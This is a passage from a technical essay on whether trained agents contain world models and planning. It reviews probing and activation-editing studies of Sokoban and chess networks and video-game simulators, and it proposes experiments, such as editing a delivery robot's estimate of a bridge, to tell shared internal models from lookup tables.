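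The researchers also edited the activations at single steps and counted how often the agent's action changed as predicted. In the table, F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The "average" column covers 24,000 edits. For the "best of three" column, they tried all three alternatives in each situation and counted a success if any worked. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how often at least one of three independent tries would succeed.

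| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best of three | Expected from three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-of-three score because the agent seemed to resist edits that would leave a box stuck. The agent may resist such edits, but the score adds little evidence that it does, because three independent tries would produce almost the same numbers. The average is a better measure of how reliably an edit works.

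The table also shows that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts the effect of editing what the probe reads. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on either one rarely worked.

Edits to the agent's own route were the most successful in Bush and colleagues' experiments but worked only 7.1 percent of the time in the later ones. Differences between the levels probably explain much of this gap. In the hand-made levels, the agent had to walk some distance before it reached any box. In ordinary levels it spends more of its time pushing boxes, and a later study of the same network found that its encoded walking directions affect its actions only when it isn't pushing one.

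The two studies also edited the network and judged success differently. Bush and colleagues marked a whole route as closed, repeated the edit at every step and judged the result by the agent's path through the level. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the relevant object stood and judged a single action. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level, and set the scores for the other directions to zero. They note that the network's representation of the rest of the board still encoded the old plan, which may have interfered with the edit. When they stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it.

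The agent also appears to need time to plan. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 points during other steps at matching times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles.

The two groups interpreted the planning process differently. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search that explores several routes in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned a value to each of several complete plans and chose the best, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search this way.

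### Rules of movement in the weights

Some of the same researchers then studied how the network builds its plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. A *channel* is one of the numbers that a layer stores for every square. Many channels correspond directly to a direction, so a high value on a square means that a box there will move that way.

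The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

Editing the channels for box movement changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the earlier probe. For the agent's movement, the rate was 53.2 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for the earlier probe. All four figures count a success if any alternative action works. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's movement support this well, but the difference for boxes is within the margin of error.

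The weights that connect these channels contain the clearest evidence of a dynamics model in any of these agents. The network computes each square's new values from the square and its neighbours, using small grids of weights called *kernels*. If the channel for "box moves right" is active on one square, a kernel activates the same channel on the next square to the right, where the box would then be. Other kernels let the path turn, or extend it backward from a target. Walls produce negative values, which stop a path and can spread back along it until the route is no longer active. If there are two routes for the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active.

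Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model because the kernels encode how each move changes a position. The rules of Sokoban never change, like the constant success rate in the grid example, so a probe on the activations would not detect them.

When the researchers multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. In another level, they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar kernels and the same competition between routes.

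This agent has much of what the agent-structure conjecture predicts, but not the separation between world model and search that Wentworth requires. The same kernels encode where a push leads and carry out the search, which is closer to the blend that Flint described. The network's design makes such a solution easy to learn, because each layer has the same layout as the board and applies the same kernels everywhere. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

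The main theorem doesn't cover Sokoban agents, however well they play. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so the agent can't get from every state to every other. The agent also has only one goal, solving the level, and its success rate isn't close to perfect. Taufeeque and colleagues trained several versions that could wait instead of moving, and these solved between 60 and 70 percent of medium-difficulty levels.

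### Look-ahead in a chess network

Further evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a larger system that researchers had not designed for such experiments. This chess engine combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search program and studied the network alone, which takes in a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. The network had been trained to imitate the results of searches, which would have favored learning some of what a search finds.

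The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each had a single winning line of at least three moves, beginning with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. A probe predicted where the piece would land on the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights.

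The untrained copy is a weak baseline here. The board position already determines the winning line, and a probe might guess the third move from features that a trained network computes for other reasons, such as which pieces are under attack. The researchers' edits therefore matter more to the argument.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original one. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the correct first move's probability by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 percent. Copying the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

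They also found that a single number in one part of the network controls how much information the first move's destination takes from the third move's. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, setting just this one to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent in the probability the network gives the correct move.

Other parts of the network seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads (components that move information between squares) whose patterns match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In 60 percent of puzzles, blocking the flow of information from the third move's square through the heads for the piece making that move had an equally large effect. This suggests that the network uses knowledge of how pieces move, which is part of the dynamics of chess. But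 it didn't have to learn all of this, because its input specifies, for each square, which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move.

These experiments show that the network uses information about a future move. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that it compares several lines of play. The edits also mostly removed information that the correct move depended on. A stricter test of use would be to replace the encoded third move with another and predict which first move the network would then choose.

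Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network sometimes computes the right move but plays another. They applied its output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The earlier study's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though the edits had somewhat smaller effects. In 97 percent of cases, the network's separate estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the correct move than after the move it played.

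The correct moves were usually checks or captures, often sacrifices, and the network tended to replace them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from a preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. An agent can therefore contain a plan that its actions don't follow. A method that infers internal structure only from competent behaviour would miss such a plan.

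Like Sokoban, chess is irreversible, since captured pieces don't return. The network also has a single goal, and what happens after its move depends on an opponent. The network's high rating, over 2600 on the website Lichess, therefore measures a different kind of competence from the one the theorem assumes.

### Networks trained to predict what happens next

We can check whether a probe can detect a dynamics model by trying it on networks that certainly have one. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems that learn to simulate video games by predicting the next image from earlier images and the player's actions. An agent can then practise inside the simulation. The table gives R² for linear probes on Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The rows for IRIS and DIAMOND show results from their best layers.

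| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

We can learn nothing about the simulators from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, because probing the raw pixels gives almost the same results. The result for the ball's position seems more informative, but the pixel baseline probably underestimates how well that position can be read from pixels. A weighted sum of pixels could in principle locate a bright ball against a plain background, and the negative R² for raw pixels suggests that the probe overfitted its training images.

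IRIS first converts each image into 16 symbols, and a transformer then predicts how the symbols change. A linear probe reads the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83 before the transformer and 0.85 at the transformer's best layer. Zhang suggests that the transformer concentrates on changes over time, which probes on single images can't fully evaluate. If a state probe does almost as well before a transformer trained to model dynamics as it does inside it, then a successful state probe on an agent can't be good evidence that the agent has a dynamics model.

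Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the simulator uses the encoded facts. But the test measured only the size of the change, and a push in almost any direction that affects the output would probably show the same pattern. A better test would check whether the simulated ball moves to the place the edit specifies. Liu and Chen obtained this kind of evidence for their colliding-discs network.

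### Recovering a model from behaviour and probing the same agent

No published study seems to have both recovered a transition function from an agent's choices and probed that agent's activations. Richens and colleagues tested their recovery procedure only on agents with a built-in model. The studies of Sokoban, chess and blind navigation examined the networks' internals but did not offer the agents bets from which a transition function could be recovered.

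Most of these agents couldn't be given the bets anyway. A Sokoban or chess network has no input for a goal such as reaching a square at most six times in ten attempts. The blind navigator accepts goals, but only as coordinates.

Richens and colleagues explain why varied goals matter by comparing their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its policy and a known environment. One environment is generally not enough to determine the goal fully, so researchers need to see the agent act optimally in several. Similarly, inferring the environment from a policy and known goals requires optimal behaviour for several goals. Watching a Sokoban agent solve levels would therefore reveal only part of what its kernels encode about how boxes move. To compare inference from behaviour directly with inspection of the network, researchers would need a network that learned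 without an explicit model, accepts compound goals and is small enough to reverse-engineer.

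## What would count for or against a structural prediction

If probes failed to find a model of the environment in a network that is competent at compound goals, that would not refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a proof doesn't depend on experiments. The probes may have been too weak, or the researchers may have applied them to the wrong layer. The network may violate a premise of the theorem, for instance by failing some goals completely. It is also possible that the theorem doesn't guarantee anything a probe can read.

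The last explanation is possible because the model may exist only as a pattern across separate runs of the network. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history, so any information they have about the world must be in their memory. Even then, its result that a decoder can recover the dynamics from that memory requires additional conditions.

An experiment can show that an agent lacks the competence the theorem assumes. For example, a transition might have probability 0.7 while the agent's bets on a hundred attempts give an estimate of 0.55. If the environment meets the theorem's conditions, the error bound then implies that the agent's regret on at least one bet is above 0.9, so the agent is not competent in the required sense.

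A successful probe doesn't confirm the theorem. Probes and edits can only test further claims about the model's form, place or use, such as that a weighted sum can read it, that it is in the middle layers, or that the agent consults it when choosing. The theorem doesn't imply any of these structural predictions, and each could be false.

An observation supports a structural prediction to the extent that it is more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false. Both the planner robot and the table robot need information about which square they are on. If a position probe succeeded on 99 percent of planners and 95 percent of table robots, success on a given robot would multiply the odds that it is a planner by only 1.04. If 80 percent of planners and 4 percent of table robots passed some other test, a pass would multiply those odds by 20.

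### Information, use or dynamics?

On one view, decodable information is enough to count as a world model. The best argument for this view is that the main theorem is about information. Richens and colleagues call learning a competent policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model, whether or not it uses the model to plan. Nayebi similarly uses "predictive world model" for any internal mechanism sufficient to determine the probabilities of future observations. The view also has a philosophical tradition behind it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes theories on which representing something means carrying information about it, as a thermometer carries information about temperature, and notes that such theories explain why probes are relevant.

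This argument works better for the theorem than for probes. The information the theorem extracts consists of differences between the agent's choices, so it can't change unless the choices do. A probe may read information that has no effect on any choice. One can therefore accept that a competent policy contains a world model and still deny that a successful probe has found one.

A second answer is that the agent must use the information. The agent-structure conjecture is about the mechanism that produces behaviour, and people care about that mechanism partly because knowing it helps predict behaviour in new situations. If an encoded map has no influence on a robot's route, reading the map won't help predict what the robot will do when a door closes.

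*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the philosopher Harding's three criteria for representation, which are that a system carries information about a fact, uses that information, and can misrepresent the fact. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each criterion with an experiment. Probes test whether the activations carry the information, and erasing the information tests whether the system uses it. If performance improves after researchers correct a wrong internal value, that is evidence that the system can misrepresent the fact.

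*Representation in large language models* rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that it explains nothing by itself. The matching experiment is still valuable, because careless edits often make a network worse but rarely improve it.

The same paper objects that Harding's criteria only show that a system represents something *for a particular task*, which makes their verdicts less general. If an agent has many goals, researchers can test for generality by checking whether the same internal record affects the agent's choices for every goal to which the record is relevant.

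A third view holds that a decoded state is not enough for a world model, even if the agent uses it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to cover the hidden state, how observations arise from it, and the effects of actions. *Agentic World Modeling* also centers its definition on the transition from one state to the next. The argument is that an agent choosing between two moves has to compare where they lead, and an encoding of the current state doesn't contain that information. The drawback is that this view excludes the board in Othello-GPT, the best-known example in the field, which does count as a world model under the weaker definition of Li and colleagues.

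The disagreement is partly about words, but the claims also differ. The main theorem shows that the agent has information about dynamics, while the conjecture is that the agent also uses it. Decoding a state from the network is not enough to show either.

### What each result implies

The table below assumes that the agent has low regret and that its confident bets depend on a fact its current observation doesn't reveal. The fact varies between episodes and may be part of the state, such as which side the charger is on, or part of the dynamics, such as how slippery the floor is. The "policy theorem" is the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, and the "memory theorem" is Nayebi's result on aliasing.

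| Probe reads the fact | Edits or swaps show use | Policy theorem | Memory theorem | Conjecture, if the fact is a state | Conjecture, if the fact is about dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No bearing | Memory is as required | Weak support | Support, strong if one record serves many goals |
| Yes | No | No bearing | Another copy exists, or the edit was incomplete | Almost no support | Almost no support |
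| No | Yes | No bearing | Memory is as required, in a code the probe missed | Weak support | Some support, but the form is unknown |
| No | No | No bearing | The search missed something | Inconclusive | Weak evidence against a single record |

The policy theorem's column has the same entry in every row because the theorem is about choices, and only an agent's choices can show whether it satisfies the theorem's premise. For the memory theorem, states and varying dynamics count the same, since both are hidden facts that the agent has to remember. Which of the two the researcher has found matters only for the conjecture.

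How much a failed search counts against a record depends on how often the same search succeeds when a record exists. Researchers could measure this by running the search on networks built to contain a known record. If the search never found a record where none existed and found 90 percent of the known ones, a failure in a new network would divide the odds of a record by ten. If it found only 30 percent, a failure would lower the odds by 30 percent.

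### An unreliable bridge

A hypothetical experiment shows what stronger evidence would look like. A delivery robot serves twelve houses, seven on the near side of a river and five on the far side. It can cross by a footbridge, which holds with probability 0.8, or by a ford, where it succeeds with probability 0.6. A failed crossing ends the delivery. The bridge's condition changes from week to week, so the robot has to infer it from recent crossings, and researchers can train a probe to read the robot's current estimate.

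The researchers train the probe only on trips to house 1, which is across the river. This week the probe reads 0.8, and the robot takes the bridge to all five far houses. They then use the probe's direction to lower the encoded value to 0.4, and send the robot to each of the twelve houses with that edit in place.

After the edit, a planner that keeps one record of the bridge should switch to the ford for all five far houses and change nothing for the other seven. A robot with a separate entry for each house, each with its own copy of the bridge's reliability, should switch only for house 1. The edit tests for a difference that Harwood describes in the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. He says that one can point to the row of a table that belongs to a particular input, which isn't possible with a program that computes the function directly. Without the edit, the two robots would choose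 the same routes, and a probe could read 0.8 from both.

Fitting the edit on a single house matters because an edit fitted on all five could change five separate entries at once, which would make the table robot look like the planner.

Robots with other designs could switch to the ford for all five houses. A robot might keep one shared record but follow a fixed rule, such as taking the ford whenever the bridge's value is below 0.6. Or the edit might make the robot avoid the bridge without changing its estimate. Two more tests separate these cases. In one, the researchers lower the value only to 0.7, which is still better than the ford. In the other, they lower it to 0.4 after heavy rain has reduced the ford's success rate to 0.3 and the robot has had time to learn this. The table gives the number of far houses for which the robot should switch to the ford.

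| Explanation | Bridge value edited to 0.7 | Edited to 0.4 | Edited to 0.4, ford at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with one shared record | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate entry for each house | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared record with a fixed cut-off | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Edit makes the robot avoid the bridge | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The robot's routes show only whether it treats the bridge as better or worse than the ford. To get a number from its choices, the researchers could use Nayebi's threshold bets, with a bridge crossing as the test and ten evenly spaced lotteries. A robot that puts the bridge at 0.8 prefers it to eight of the lotteries, and one that puts it at 0.4 prefers it to four. After the edit, the probe's reading and the estimate from the robot's choices should both fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If the probe reads 0.4 but the choices still give 0.8, the researchers have edited a copy that doesn't determine these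 choices.

The edit lowers the robot's chance of completing each far delivery from 0.8 to 0.6, a regret of 0.25, and the estimate recovered from its choices describes the edited record instead of the real bridge. The reverse experiment avoids this problem by fixing a record that is already wrong. After a run of bad luck, the robot's record might be 0.4 although the bridge still holds with probability 0.8. Correcting the record should raise its success rate at all five far houses from 0.6 to 0.8, and random damage is very unlikely to do that.

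The researchers should also test houses absent from training. Alex Altair suggests in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that a larger class of environments could expose a finite lookup table, because the table would lack the necessary rows. A planner should find a route to a thirteenth house across the river, and switch to the ford when the edit is in place. A robot that receives coordinates might also succeed by copying its route to the nearest familiar house, so some of the new houses should stand on the near bank, directly opposite a house the robot knows.

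Testing a network on new tasks also helps when a probe can read several different descriptions of the world from the same activations. Vafa and colleagues point out that ordinary probing doesn't show which description the network uses, which is one reason they test how it extrapolates on new tasks.

### Designs between a planner and a table

Trained networks will probably fall somewhere between these designs. A network might, for example, contain a few partial models. To check for this, the researchers could fit the edit on each of the five far houses in turn and test it on the other four. If an edit fitted on any one of houses 1, 2 and 3 works on the other two but not on houses 4 and 5, the robot probably has two records of the bridge. Each would be a dynamics model that serves only some of the robot's goals.

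A network may also combine a model with habits. Suppose the edit changes the route on 60 percent of far trips. The robot might always switch for three houses and never for the other two, or it might switch on 60 percent of trips to every house. The first pattern suggests that the network uses the record for only three houses, and the second suggests that the record and something else both influence the route on every trip. An average over all trips would not distinguish the two patterns. Li and colleagues accept an approximate match with their definition, but treat it as evidence for a world model that only partially explains the network's behaviour.

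Li and colleagues note that a transformer may read and write the same world model at several layers, so an effective edit may have to change several layers together. A planner that works this way could fail the bridge test if the researchers edited only one layer.

An agent like Alex Flint's, which draws new candidate models at every planning step, would be even harder to test because it has no lasting record to edit. Its choices would still give an estimate of about 0.8. Altering one candidate would barely change the plan, but altering the process that scores the candidates might reroute all five trips. This agent uses information about the bridge for every relevant goal but doesn't have the separate world model that Wentworth's version of the conjecture requires.

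One of Nayebi's corollaries concerns "informational modularity". It assumes that an agent's tests fall into blocks, such as questions about the bridge and questions about the houses, and shows that low regret limits how much the agent can forget within each block. The limit is weaker for blocks that come up less often. With a test margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.02, the witnessed aliasing mass within a block is at most 0.12 if the block makes up half of all tests, and at most 0.6 if it makes up a tenth. The corollary does not require a separate subsystem for each block, because a single set of entangled numbers could preserve the distinctions in all of them.

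Finally, an agent can use a model without searching. The robot with the fixed cut-off uses one record of the bridge for all five far houses but never compares routes. It would be evidence for the conjecture's claim about world models and against its claim about search. The Sokoban network does search, but it doesn't keep its model separate from its search.

### Counterexamples to the conjecture

The number of such agents needed to refute the conjecture depends on its wording. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* says that a system which steers the world robustly is "very likely" to have a world model and a search process, so a single exception would be weak evidence against it. To test this version, researchers would need to examine many agents and replace "very likely" with a specific probability. For instance, if at least 95 percent of qualifying agents had the predicted structure,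 the chance of finding five or more exceptions among 20 independently chosen agents would be at most about one in 400.

Altair's version would set a minimum degree of agent structure for every policy that meets certain limits on length and performance, so one clear exception would refute it. But he hasn't yet defined the degree of structure, so nobody can say whether the robot with the fixed cut-off is an exception.

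Wentworth demands more of a disproof than of a proof. A proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all of them. This is reasonable for a conjecture that is still vague, since a counterexample may only reveal a badly worded premise. When a commenter asked whether one counterexample would be enough, the reply was that it could be in principle, but might instead show that the problem's description was missing something.

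Wentworth's requirement of robustness was a sensible correction, but if researchers add a condition after every counterexample, no experiment can count against the conjecture. To avoid this, they would have to specify the premise, the measure of structure and the search method before looking inside any agent.

### Could researchers run such tests on large models?

Experiments that edit facts in language models are the nearest equivalent. They usually change a model's weights instead of its activations, and test its answers to questions instead of its choices between actions. But they also test whether changing one fact changes everything that depends on it and nothing else.

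So far, neither part works reliably. *SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method of the same name and compares it with two others, AlphaEdit and MEMIT, on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the edited models' answers.

| Question type | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, with another name for the subject | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 21% | 26% | 19% |
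| Other facts about the same subject | 60% | 50% | 22% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT make the new fact available under any name for its subject, so they change more than the answer to one question. Yet the edited models still get most of the logical consequences wrong, like a robot that switches to the ford for only one house. They also get many facts wrong that the edit shouldn't have affected. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes similar damage to apparently unrelated facts whose internal representations are close to that of the edited fact. The equivalent in the bridge experiment would be a robot that also changes its routes to houses on the near side.

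These failures don't show that language models store related facts in separate entries. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier study in which edits to the weights carried over to fewer than half of the related facts. The same study found that models did better when researchers stated the new fact in the prompt. The models could evidently work out at least some of the consequences, so the weight edits may have missed whatever record the models normally use. The survey therefore goes too far in treating the result as proof that models can't update connected knowledge together.

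The bridge experiment would need the same comparison. Researchers could describe the twelve houses, the crossings and the lotteries in words to an agent built on a language model, so it would be fairly easy to infer its estimate of the bridge's reliability from its choices. They could then state in the prompt that the bridge holds only 40 percent of the time. If the agent still took the bridge to some of the five far houses, its planning would be unreliable, and editing its internal state would reveal little about how it stores the number. If it switched routes for all five, it could at least plan with a value it had been given.

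The internal edit would be much harder, because nobody knows in advance which layers of a large model hold such a value, how many copies there are, or what else an edit would disturb. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. In a large model, a failed edit would therefore be weak evidence against a shared record. But if an edit fitted on one house switched the route for all five, and only when the bridge's value fell below the ford's, that result would be hard to explain without a shared record that the agent uses.
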